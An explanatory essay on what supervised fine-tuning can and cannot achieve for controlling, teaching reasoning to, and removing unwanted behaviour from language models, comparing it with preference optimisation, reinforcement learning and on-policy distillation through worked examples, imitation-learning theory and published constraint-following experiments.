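# What supervised fine-tuning can and cannot do for control, reasoning and the removal of unwanted behaviour in language models

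## How supervised fine-tuning works and what is asked of it

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a language model by training it on example answers. The developer starts with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next but has not been trained to follow instructions. The developer then trains the model further on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers worth copying, so that it gives those answers a higher probability. Sometimes people write the answers, but often another model, called the teacher, writes them for the model being trained, called the student.

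Base models need some training of this sort before most people can use them. An explainer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives an example. If a user asks the pretrained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for the capital of France, it may continue with "(2 points)", as if the question were on an exam. That is a plausible continuation of internet text, but it doesn't help the user. Training on demonstrations makes an answer the more likely continuation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual order, in which SFT comes first and training on human preferences or on scores follows.

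### From token probabilities to the loss

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. The vocabulary is large: Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, give 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA. The probabilities depend on the prompt and on whatever part of the answer is already in place. The software draws one token, appends it, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

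P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

SFT takes the negative logarithm of each factor and adds them up. The result is the loss, the number that training tries to make smaller:

SFT loss = − Σ log P(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, and training averages it over all the demonstrations. Pretraining uses the same formula on far more text, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out. SFT uses different text and usually leaves the prompt tokens out of the sum.

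Suppose the prompt is "What is seven times eight? Answer in words" and the demonstration is "fifty-six", treated here as three tokens: "fifty", the hyphen and "six". (A real answer also ends with a stop marker, left out here.) If the model gives "fifty" a probability of 0.5, the hyphen 0.9 after "fifty", and "six" 0.4 after the hyphen, the whole answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.18. With natural logarithms, the three terms of the loss are 0.693, 0.105 and 0.916, which add up to about 1.71, or −log 0.18. Most of the loss comes from "six", so training pushes hardest to raise that token's probability. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 reduces the loss to 1.31.

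Now suppose that the model's most likely third token was "four", at 0.5, so it was more likely to answer "fifty-four" than "fifty-six". The formula doesn't include the probability of "four". That probability falls only because the probabilities at a position must add up to one, and the loss is 1.31 whether "four" ends at 0.4 or 0.1.

During training, the earlier tokens come from the demonstration, so the model always predicts "six" after a correct "fifty-". In use, the earlier tokens are the model's own. If it opens with "forty", it must continue from a mistake that this demonstration never covered, and one error can lead to more.

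### The same prompt under preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

Preference optimisation trains on pairs of answers. For the multiplication prompt the dataset would hold "fifty-six" as the preferred answer and "fifty-four" as the rejected one. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from the paper by Rafailov and colleagues. It compares the model in training with a frozen reference copy, usually the model as SFT left it:

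DPO loss = − log σ( β × [ log P(preferred)/P_ref(preferred) − log P(rejected)/P_ref(rejected) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference. At the start the model and its reference copy give the same probabilities, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training then raises "six" from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers "four" from 0.5 to 0.25. The preferred answer is now one and a half times as likely as before, and the rejected one is half as likely. With β set to 1 for simplicity, the loss falls to −log 0.75, or 0.29. It would fall by the same amount if the preferred answer kept its old probability and the rejected one dropped to a third of its own. DPO therefore rewards widening the gap between the two answers, and making the rejected answer less likely is one way to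 do that.

Reinforcement learning (RL) requires prompts and a way of scoring answers, but no example answers. The model writes complete answers, known as rollouts, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward is verifiable when a program can compute the score, for instance by checking the final number or counting the words. Otherwise, developers usually train a second model on human comparisons to produce the score. *Select and Improve* (2026) contrasts SFT, which maximises the log-probability of given answers, with RL, which maximises the expected reward on sampled ones. If the scorer accepts only "fifty-six", the expected reward on our prompt is 0.18, the model's probability of giving that answer. Many versions of RL also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

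Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is an RL method common in work on reasoning. If the model produces four rollouts, "fifty-six", "fifty-four", "fifty-four" and "forty-eight", and only the first is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. The correct rollout gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and every token in a rollout gets that rollout's weight. GRPO therefore penalises wrong answers, but crudely, because it also penalises "fifty" in the two rollouts where only the last token was wrong. If all four rollouts had failed, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group about which answer to prefer.

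In these comparisons, it is easy to confuse who wrote the training text with the kind of signal that training attaches to it, such as a token to copy, a preference or a score. On-policy data are answers sampled from the current version of the model being trained; off-policy data come from anywhere else, including people, teacher models and older versions of the same model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey around this distinction because it determines which unfinished answers the model practises continuing. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) treats the source of the text and the training signal as separate choices, and the two can vary independently in practice. For example, a developer can sample answers from the current model, discard the wrong ones and apply the plain SFT loss to the rest. In on-policy distillation,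 the student also generates the rollouts, but a teacher's token probabilities serve as the target.

| Method | Who writes the training answers | Signal | Is a bad answer marked as bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or a teacher | The answer's tokens | No |
| SFT on the model's own filtered answers | The current model | The tokens of answers that passed a check | No, failures drop out of the data |
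| DPO in its usual form | Whoever supplied a fixed set of pairs, often an earlier version of the model | Which of two answers is better | Yes, relative to the preferred answer |
| RL | The current model | A score for each answer | Yes, when it scores below average |
| On-policy distillation | The current model (the student) | The teacher's token probabilities | Not by a label, but tokens that the teacher rates as unlikely lose probability |

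The last column follows a distinction from *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024). A method has a "negative gradient" if it explicitly lowers the probability of some answers. DPO and RL have one, but training on filtered good answers does not, regardless of who or what wrote the answers.

Some methods fall between on-policy and off-policy training. DPO pairs may start out as the model's own answers, but they become outdated as training changes the model. Online DPO samples new pairs during training. Some RL methods take several updates from one batch of rollouts, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls "slightly off-policy".

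### Three demands

People ask SFT for three rather different things, and complaints about it usually concern one of them.

The first thing asked of supervised fine-tuning is control. For example, a museum might want every reply from the chat guide on its website to be exactly three sentences long and in the voice of a gruff nineteenth-century lamplighter. A program can count the sentences to measure constraint adherence, the share of explicit requirements that an answer meets. The voice is harder to check. The model also has to maintain it throughout the conversation, but can gradually slip out of character, which researchers call persona drift.

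Supervised fine-tuning is also used to teach reasoning. Suppose a tenant asks what she owes for the quarter, and the answer takes ten steps, covering rent, a credit for a broken boiler, heating at two tariffs and other items. The model writes out the steps before the total, which is called a chain of thought. Later steps can depend on earlier ones, so step seven uses the result of step six. The model should also cope when the tariff rules change next quarter. An out-of-distribution test checks this by using inputs or rules that differ from the training data in some defined way.

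The third thing people ask of supervised fine-tuning is to remove unwanted behaviour. For example, a games company might build a chat assistant on a base model trained partly on abusive forum posts, then find slurs in its replies. The company wants the assistant to stop using slurs, even when a player tries to provoke one, and not to start again after the next round of training.

A person can state all three standards without giving an example, but SFT receives only examples. Chaudhari and colleagues describe how SFT trains a model to imitate good summaries without ever defining what makes a summary good. The lamplighter's demonstrations may be sixty tokens long, and whether the model stops after the third sentence depends largely on the stop marker, which is one of about sixty terms in the loss. If the demonstrations are clean, a slur that the company wants to remove appears in none of those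 terms.

That gap is only a reason for suspicion. A model that assigned a probability near 1 to the right token at every position would stop after three sentences, get the tenant's total right and use no slurs. The dispute is over how close SFT comes to this with the data, training time and models that people have.

### Four possible causes of failure

When a model fails one of these demands after SFT, the fault can lie in four places.

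The problem may lie in the loss, which weights every token of the demonstration equally and has no term for any other answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite SFT as a form of RL in which an exact copy of the demonstration earns a reward of one divided by its current probability, and everything else earns zero. For "fifty-six" at 0.18 the reward would be about 5.6, and for a demonstration at 0.01 it would be 100. The less probable a demonstration is under the model, the more strongly training therefore pushes the model towards it. Statisticians have good reasons for using the negative logarithm, among them that it favours accurate probabilities, but *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) remarks that hardly anyone had asked whether it suits SFT. If the loss is the cause, better data should not fully solve the problem.

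Problems with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may come from the source of the data. Demonstrations from people or a teacher model train the model on partial answers that it might never produce itself, and they can also be of poor quality. One way to test this explanation is to keep the SFT loss and change only who writes the answers. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. The model samples eight answers per question, and a filter keeps those that are correct and within 3,500 tokens. Training then uses either a fixed set of these answers or a set that the current model keeps replacing.

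A third possible explanation for differences between SFT and RL is the amount and variety of data or training. In the RL runs in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model produced eight rollouts for each prompt, whereas an SFT set with the same prompts had one correct answer for each, and so much less text. Hou and colleagues therefore also build SFT sets that match RL in the number of correct rollouts, and then in the number of all rollouts, including wrong ones. Length of training raises a similar problem, since a model may behave quite differently after eight passes over its data than after one.

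Last, the base model may not be able to do what the demonstrations show. Researchers can test this by training weaker and stronger models on the same data, as *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does with models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. RL can fail for the same reason, as the group of four failed rollouts shows.

Two of these causes, the source of the answers and the ability of the model, are hard to separate completely, because an answer that is foreign to a weak model may be routine for a strong one. Published comparisons of SFT with RL have often varied several causes at once, which makes it hard to tell what SFT itself can do. Ren and colleagues list one comparison without long chains of thought in training, one with few passes over the training data, and one with answers of uneven quality.

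### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theoretical work derives results from the loss and some assumptions about the data and the model. It is the best way to show that a weakness is inherent in imitation, but it cannot show that real models meet those assumptions.

Controlled training experiments can attribute a failure to a cause if they change one thing and hold everything else fixed, but this is hard to do. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces weak SFT baselines in several published comparisons to software bugs and badly chosen settings, which belong to none of the four causes and are not evidence about SFT itself. Experiments that change the method, by changing the loss or who or what wrote the data, provide the most direct evidence about causes. For example, if a new loss fixes a failure on the same data, the old loss contributed to that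 failure.

Measuring a model's probabilities can reveal changes that sampling its answers would miss. If a slur appears in one reply out of 10,000, a test of 200 replies will miss it about 98% of the time, but the model's probabilities can still show whether training changed how likely the slur is. They don't measure how often users will steer the model into a context where that likelihood matters.

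Durability tests measure whether a behaviour that is rare right after SFT (suppression) comes back when the model is later trained on something else. Researchers often run these tests on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to show a known bad behaviour, so that they know what to look for. A poor result counts against SFT in particular only if other methods do better after the same later training.

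Developers' own results come from models that people use, at a scale few outside groups can match. Comparing scores before and after each stage of training shows what that stage added. But when a developer moves from SFT to RL, the loss, the source of the data and the amount of training usually all change, and RL starts from the model that SFT produced.

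## What theory says about learning from demonstrations

A model that has learned to reproduce "fifty-six" has had no practice in continuing from "forty". Robotics researchers studied this problem long before chat assistants existed, as part of imitation learning, where a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's next action in each recorded situation. SFT is behaviour cloning in which each action is a token, each situation is the prompt plus the unfinished answer, and the expert is the person or teacher model that wrote the demonstrations. Theorems about behaviour cloning therefore apply to SFT when their assumptions hold.

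### How one mistake can lead to more

Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver. The driver never left the road, so the recordings contain no examples of getting back onto it. Once the program drifts off the road, it may well drift further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case, using a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper:

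expected cost of the learner ≤ expected cost of the expert + T² × ε

Here T is the number of steps, and each step incurs a penalty between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the average probability per step that the learner departs from the expert, measured only in situations that the expert reaches. One factor of T arises because the learner can make a mistake at any step, so the probability of at least one mistake over T steps is at most Tε. The other arises because a mistake can take the learner into situations the demonstrations don't cover. In the worst case, every remaining step then goes wrong, which can add a total penalty of up to T.

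With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, a learner whose mistakes did not affect later steps would make 0.1 mistakes per run on average. The bound allows 10. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen that comes close to this bound. His formula gives 4.7 mistakes with these numbers. It describes a chain of yes-or-no outputs, each computed from the one before, where a mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake flips it back. The tenant's bill is similar if the model keeps a running total, because one wrong addition makes every later total wrong even if the later additions are correct.

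In many tasks, an expert could soon recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert would be back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. For a learner with error rate ε in the situations its own actions lead to, the extra penalty is then at most uTε, so it grows only in proportion to the task's length, T.

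To get a low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, the learner has to train on them. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), proposed by Ross and colleagues, does this in rounds. In each round, the learner acts, the expert labels the situations it got into with the right actions, and the learner trains on the new labels together with all the old ones. On-policy distillation has the same structure, with the teacher's token probabilities as the labels.

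All this requires an expert that can give the right next step after any mistake. *Fixing exposure bias with imitation learning needs powerful oracles* (Hormann and Sokolov, 2021) tested a relative of DAgger on translation between German and English. Its expert searched an older statistical translation system's candidates for the one closest to a human reference. On BLEU, a score for overlap with the reference, the expert beat the neural translator by more than 25 points when it started from scratch or from a piece of the reference. When it had to continue imperfect translations, its score dropped by 20 points or more. After training on the expert's corrections, the translator scored at best 34.1 on the test set, down from 34.3. The expert caused this failure, but a teacher language model could have the same weakness, since a student's garbled partial answer may be as unlike the teacher's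 training data as it is unlike the student's.

### The 37% calculation

A simpler version of the worry requires only basic probability. If each step of an answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, then a 100-step answer has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of containing no errors. For a 500-step answer, the chance is below 1%.

This argument is separate from the quadratic bound because it treats mistakes as independent. A mistake at step 20 doesn't affect step 21, and the expected number of mistakes in 100 steps is exactly one. The argument also isn't specific to SFT, since a model trained by RL with the same independent error rate would have the same 37%.

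Independence is a strong assumption because errors cluster. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 90% of prompts and makes mistakes at 10% of steps on the rest. Its average error rate is 1% per step, but about 90% of its 100-step answers contain no errors. An answer can also contain an error and still be right in the end, because the model may write a wrong line in its chain of thought and correct it two lines later. A calculation that assumes independence counts that answer as a failure.

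### Exposure bias in text generation

In text generation, the problem of unfamiliar situations is known as "exposure bias". Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) chose the term in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* because the model sees only correct preceding words during training, never its own. They used recurrent networks, an older design than today's language models, but the problem is the same.

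The obvious fix of putting some of the model's own words into the training input can create targets that don't fit that input, because the targets still come from the demonstration. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the demonstration is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The next target is still the demonstration's fifth word, so training pushes the model to write "walk" twice.

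Their method starts with ordinary imitation and gradually switches to RL, using a score for the whole sentence. It beat imitation on summarisation, translation and image captioning. This doesn't show that exposure bias was why imitation did worse, because the method changed both the training signal and the source of the text. Hormann and Sokolov make the same criticism of RL results in translation generally.

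Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, tried to measure how errors accumulate as a model generates text. They had the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, continue 20,000 openings of Wikipedia articles, each 50 tokens long, up to a total length of 512 tokens. The expert had to supply next-token probabilities after any text, so they used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same articles. They compared the model's error per token on real text with its error on text it had generated. If earlier errors did not make later ones more likely, total error would grow in proportion to length.

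It grew faster, along a curve that they describe as nearly quadratic. How much faster depended on the way they picked tokens:

| Way of picking tokens | Error beyond proportional growth |
|---|---|
| Beam search (keeps several candidate continuations and returns the likeliest) | 70% |
| Greedy (always the likeliest token) | 61% |
| Sampling from the model's probabilities | 39% |
| Sampling from flattened probabilities (temperature 1.2) | 25% |

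These effects are real but small compared with the worst case, since the quadratic bound would allow an excess of about 51,000% at 512 tokens. The curve bends upwards, as the theory predicts, but only gently.

The same trained weights produced all four figures, so part of the accumulation comes from how the developer generates text. With greedy search, the model got stuck in loops, such as repeating one sentence about a blockade. Random sampling mostly avoided loops, but the text didn't always make sense. In the sample at temperature 1.2, General Grant is arrested at a "Battle of Camp Amish".

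Arora and colleagues also checked whether perplexity, the standard measure of a language model, reflects the problem. Perplexity uses the probabilities that a model assigns to real text, as the SFT loss does. Its logarithm correlated almost perfectly with the error per token (0.9997) but only loosely with the accumulated error per token (0.40). A low loss on held-out demonstrations is therefore weak evidence about how well a model generates long answers.

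This experiment has limitations. The expert was itself a GPT-2, and its probabilities after fifty repetitions of a sentence are a doubtful guide to what a good writer would write next. The model was tiny by current standards and had no instruction training. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge a 2019 study by He and colleagues, who found that language models tend to recover from bad prefixes by themselves.

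### When the number of steps drops out

The quadratic bound limits the loss in performance for a given error rate. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) bound the loss after training on n demonstrations, and for an important class of cases their bound does not depend on the length of the task.

Their conditions are:

- Some setting of the model's weights reproduces the expert exactly.
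- The total reward for an answer lies between 0 and a fixed R, however long the answer is. One point for a correct final total satisfies this.
- The model uses the same weights at every step, as a transformer does, so that its complexity needn't grow with length.
- Training minimises the log loss, which is the SFT loss.

If the expert also has just one answer for each prompt, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

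expert's expected reward − student's expected reward ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

|Π| is the number of different models that training could choose between, a measure of complexity. The number of steps doesn't appear. The standard analysis, for a loss that merely counts disagreements with the expert, has an extra factor of T.

The reason is that the log loss adds up over the whole demonstration. If a model has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, its loss is higher than that of a model that always agrees with the expert by 1.0 on a 100-step demonstration and by 10 on a 1,000-step one. Longer demonstrations therefore make thinly spread errors easier to detect, which offsets the extra chances to slip. The errors that remain after training are mostly concentrated in a small share of answers, like the one bad prompt in ten above.

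Most experts have more than one way to answer. For them the guarantee is weaker, because halving the leading term of the gap takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for an expert with a single answer. The guarantee still doesn't depend on length if the total reward is bounded. Length matters when every step earns its own reward, as when a judge scores each turn of a long conversation for staying in character. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can then grow with the square of the number of steps, even for methods like DAgger that query the expert during training.

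Under the conditions Foster and colleagues assume, letting the learner question the expert does not generally improve how error depends on the length of the task, but it can help for other reasons. They construct a two-step task in which the expert's first move is extremely hard to imitate, but a mistake there is easy to correct at the second step. A learner that can question the expert can give up on copying the first move and learn the correction, whereas one with only recordings has to master the first move, which can take far more data.

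Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap to the expert hardly changed, or even narrowed, as the task grew from 50 to 500 steps. The exception was the one language task, in which small transformers learned to close brackets in the right order. With a fixed number of demonstrations, longer sequences produced a larger gap. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert becoming more complex as sequences lengthen, and show that a measure based on the size of its weights also rose. That would fit the theorem, but the measure is rough, and someone training on this task would still need more data for longer answers.

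Foster and colleagues' theorem refutes the general claim that error accumulation is a fundamental limit of next-token prediction, which they attribute to Yann LeCun among others. They expect that the accumulation seen in practice arises because the architecture, data or optimisation makes the expert's distribution hard to learn well. Errors can still accumulate in any model that has learned its expert imperfectly, which includes every real model, but learning by imitation does not by itself mean that long answers must fail.

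### Why the perfect learner copies frequencies

These theorems don't require the expert to be good. A student that minimises the log loss approaches the distribution the demonstrations come from, including any unwanted behaviour.

Take a company whose demonstrations for one prompt are 70% formal and 30% casual, and let q be the model's probability of a formal reply. Ignoring differences in wording within each style, the average loss is

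−0.7 × log q − 0.3 × log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. A model that was formal 99% of the time would have a loss of 1.39, because each casual demonstration would then cost 4.6. A model that was always formal would have an infinite loss. The perfect learner is therefore casual 30% of the time, and more demonstrations in the same proportions only bring it closer to 30%.

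A perfect student also reproduces errors in the data at the rate they occur. If 2% of the lamplighter's demonstrations run to four sentences, and nothing in the prompt predicts which, the student breaks the three-sentence limit in 2% of its replies. The problem comes partly from the loss, which doesn't mark the long replies as mistakes, and partly from the data, since a developer who can find and delete those replies solves it without changing the loss.

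If the casual replies all went to customers who wrote casually, the model could learn that pattern and be reliably formal with everyone else. The model learns to vary its replies at random only when the prompt doesn't explain the variation in the training data. The developer can also shift the odds when generating text. If the first word settles the style, always picking the most likely token produces only formal replies. The developer could instead change the loss, as in dynamic fine-tuning, which gives improbable tokens less influence on training.

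### The two directions of KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it gives different values depending on which comes first. SFT minimises the divergence from the data to the model, often called forward KL:

KL(data ‖ model) = Σ P_data(answer) × log [ P_data(answer) / P_model(answer) ]

The average SFT loss equals this divergence plus a constant that depends only on the data. In the example the constant is 0.61, so the loss is 0.61 at q = 0.7, where the divergence is zero. The sum weights each answer by how often it occurs *in the data*, so the loss is very high if the model gives almost no probability to an answer that the data contain.

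RL with a penalty for drifting from a reference model usually has the divergence the other way round, as reverse KL:

KL(model ‖ reference) = Σ P_model(answer) × log [ P_model(answer) / P_reference(answer) ]

Reverse KL weights each answer by the model's own probability of giving it. An answer that the model never gives contributes nothing, however common it is under the reference. Reverse KL is large when the model writes things that the reference would almost never write. A model that is always formal has a reverse KL of only 0.36 from the 70/30 mixture, while its forward KL is infinite.

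Maximising the reward minus β times this penalty is equivalent to minimising KL(model ‖ target), where the target's probabilities are proportional to P_reference × exp(reward/β). Suppose the reference is the 70/30 model, formal replies earn 1, casual ones earn 0, and β is 0.5. The target is then formal 94.5% of the time. With a smaller β, it would be closer to 100%.

This improvement comes from the reward, not from the direction of the divergence. With a 70/30 target, reverse KL would also be lowest at q = 0.7. A flexible enough model ends up matching the target whichever direction of the divergence it minimises.

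The direction of the KL divergence matters when the model can't match the target. Suppose 70% of the demonstrated replies have a formal greeting and sign-off, and the other 30% have a casual greeting and sign-off. A model too weak to connect the two parts picks the style of each separately. Minimising forward KL makes each part formal with probability 0.7, so the greeting and sign-off clash in 42% of the model's replies (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), though they never clash in the demonstrations. Reverse KL is infinite for any model that ever produces a clash, so minimising it gives a model that always uses the more common formal style. That model never mixes styles, but it also never writes a casual reply.

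### What the theorems assume

The weak model in the last example does not meet the first of Foster and colleagues' conditions, since no setting of its weights reproduces the expert. The damage grows with the length of the reply. If the style shows in ten places instead of two, the model writes a fully formal reply after SFT only 0.7^10, or 3%, of the time, and nearly all the other replies mix the two styles. The model could still always be formal, and that would be no worse than it was with two places.

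Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this situation in general in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They compare how far the trained model and the best available model are from the expert. With the log loss, the trained model's squared distance can exceed the best possible one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. They show that a modified loss can hold the factor to roughly that level, but that no loss that adds up errors token by token, including those used in interactive methods, does fundamentally better in the worst case.

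The data contain the information needed to avoid the problem, and Rohatgi and colleagues identify a procedure that would extract it, but the procedure requires too much computation to be practical. They prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can remove most of the dependence on length for a simplified class of language models. Efficient algorithms can divide the length-dependent factor by any fixed constant, at least when the vocabulary has just two tokens.

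Foster and colleagues include a small student trained on a powerful teacher's answers among their examples of a model that can't represent its expert. The older worry about length is therefore best founded for such models, although the result concerns the worst case. They show that the dependence on length disappears again if the best available student never gives a very low probability to anything the teacher is likely to write.

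The theory also assumes that training finds the best weights. The guarantee of Foster and colleagues still holds if training falls slightly short, but it is far too loose to predict a particular model's performance. For a model with 7 billion weights stored in 16 bits each, log|Π| is about 78 billion. With 10,000 demonstrations and a reward of at most 1, the bound on the gap is then about 60 million, although the gap can't exceed 1. The theorem is useful for understanding how error changes with length, but a developer can't use it to determine whether 10,000 demonstrations are enough or whether a given model will keep to three sentences.

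The theorems also assume a fixed expert whose answers depend only on what the student can read, but people who write demonstrations often know more than that. A clerk may have looked up the tenant's boiler credit in a file that the prompt doesn't include. To a student that sees only the prompt, the amount is random. A perfect learner gives each amount as often as the demonstrations do, so it confidently makes up a plausible credit.

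Finally, the guarantees cover only prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. They don't extend to next quarter's tariff rules, or to bills with thirty steps when the demonstrations had ten. Foster and colleagues find that length doesn't matter by comparing models that were each trained and evaluated at a single length. Their theorem is therefore compatible with experiments that report SFT models collapsing on tasks longer than their demonstrations.

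## Training experiments on explicit constraints

If a model meets each of five constraints in a prompt 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all five in about 77% of its answers (0.95^5). To meet all five 95% of the time, it would have to meet each one about 99% of the time. Users usually want all their requirements met at once, so a model can meet each constraint at a high rate and still disappoint many of them. Except where noted, the scores below are shares of answers that meet every constraint in the prompt.

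### What the ideal model would do

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, worked out what training on a constraint should aim for. They used GPT-2, a base model, so their constraints applied to everything the model wrote. One of their examples is that every text must be about sports. By their criterion, the best target is the original model with the offending texts taken out:

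P_target(text) = P_original(text) / Z if the text meets the constraint, and 0 otherwise

Z is the share of the original model's texts that meet the constraint. If GPT-2 writes about sports in one text out of 50, Z is 0.02, and each sports text is 50 times as likely under the target. Sports texts keep their probabilities relative to one another, so the target keeps the original model's fluency. Of all the distributions that always meet the constraint, the target has the smallest KL(target ‖ original).

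A developer can sample from this target by generating texts with the original model and deleting those that break the constraint. SFT on the remaining texts then trains the model toward the target distribution. Khalifa and colleagues point out that if their algorithm, an adaptation of RL, could sample directly from the target, it would differ from ordinary supervised training only in using fresh samples instead of a fixed training set.

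The SFT loss can therefore teach a hard constraint in principle, but getting enough examples is difficult. If Z is 0.02, a developer needs about 500,000 samples to get 10,000 demonstrations. With three independent constraints that are each that rare, only one text in 125,000 satisfies all three. A developer with only a few thousand texts may train on them for many epochs, and the model then begins to memorise the texts as well as learn the constraint. The loss on held-out texts then rises, even if more of the model's outputs satisfy the constraint.

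Khalifa and colleagues also consider constraints on a whole collection of texts, such as requiring half of them to mention a female character. Ordinary RL can't express this kind of constraint because it scores answers one at a time, and a single text can't meet or break it. SFT can express it because it trains the model to copy the frequencies in the data, which is what the developer wants here.

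### Imitating a teacher that RL has trained

Chat assistants face a harder task because each prompt brings its own constraints. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on HIR-16K, a set of 16,968 prompts with 5 to 17 constraints each, about seven on average. Code can check the constraints in just over 60% of the prompts, and a language model judges the rest.

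They trained two students that could already follow instructions, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. The smaller student's teacher was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, which they had first trained by RL on the same prompts. The larger student's teacher was a copy of the student itself after the same kind of RL. For SFT, each student made three passes over its teacher's answers to all the prompts. The scores are averages over seven tests of instruction following:

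| Training | 1.5B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original instruction training | 32.3% | 59.4% |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 44.9% | 61.3% |
| RL, reward only if every constraint is met | 37.5% | 62.8% |
| RL, reward equal to the share of constraints met | 41.7% | 62.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 47.6% | 61.9% |
| On-policy distillation with a signal for each constraint | 51.4% | 64.3% |
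| The teacher | 57.8% | 62.8% |

On the smaller student, SFT beat both forms of RL. One likely reason is that a weak model seldom gets the all-or-nothing reward. If it meets each of seven constraints 60% of the time, it meets all seven in about 3% of its answers, and about 80% of groups of eight rollouts contain no success for RL to learn from. RL scored higher with partial credit, which fits this explanation. SFT avoids the problem because the student trains on good answers that the teacher found through RL. The result therefore supports using RL on a larger model and SFT on a smaller one, rather than doing without RL.

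On the larger student, SFT did slightly worse than RL. The teacher was hardly better than this student, so the student had less to learn from it. Differences of about a point are also weak evidence without repeated training runs.

SFT and on-policy distillation use the same teacher and prompts, so they are the closest comparison. On-policy distillation beat SFT by 2.7 points on the smaller student and 0.6 on the larger one. But Zheng and colleagues report its results after 24,000 updates on roughly three million rollouts, whereas three passes over the SFT data amount to about 400 updates. On the smaller student, SFT achieved more than four-fifths of on-policy distillation's improvement with a fixed set of 16,968 answers. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from the source of the text and how much from the extra training.

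Unlike plain SFT, the method with the highest average singles out the tokens that matter to each constraint, which is information that a demonstration lacks. For each constraint, the teacher scores the student's answer a second time with that constraint deleted from the prompt. If a prompt forbids commas and the student writes one, the teacher gives the comma a higher probability without the rule than with it, and this difference lowers the comma's reward.

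### Constraints that training did not cover

A model may learn the constraints in its training data without learning to follow constraints in general. The standard test, IFEval, has only 25 types of constraint, and developers often generate training data from the same list. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether models can follow constraints they weren't trained on.

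Pyatkin and colleagues collected 58 new types of constraint, some from people who use language models and some written to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. One type requires a response to contain two statements for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. A short program can check each type. The researchers attached these constraints to user requests that had never been public, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. The test has 300 prompts.

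Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval at the time, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the familiar constraints. But they also chose IFBench's new constraints to be challenging, so part of the gap reflects difficulty rather than novelty.

The HIR-16K experiment suggests that novelty matters too. About 41% of its training prompts use IFEval-style constraints. SFT raised the 1.5B student's IFEval score from 43.6% to 66.7%, but its IFBench score only from 15.3% to 21.6%. The 4B student's IFBench score stayed at about 30% after SFT and after ordinary on-policy distillation, while RL raised it by about three points.

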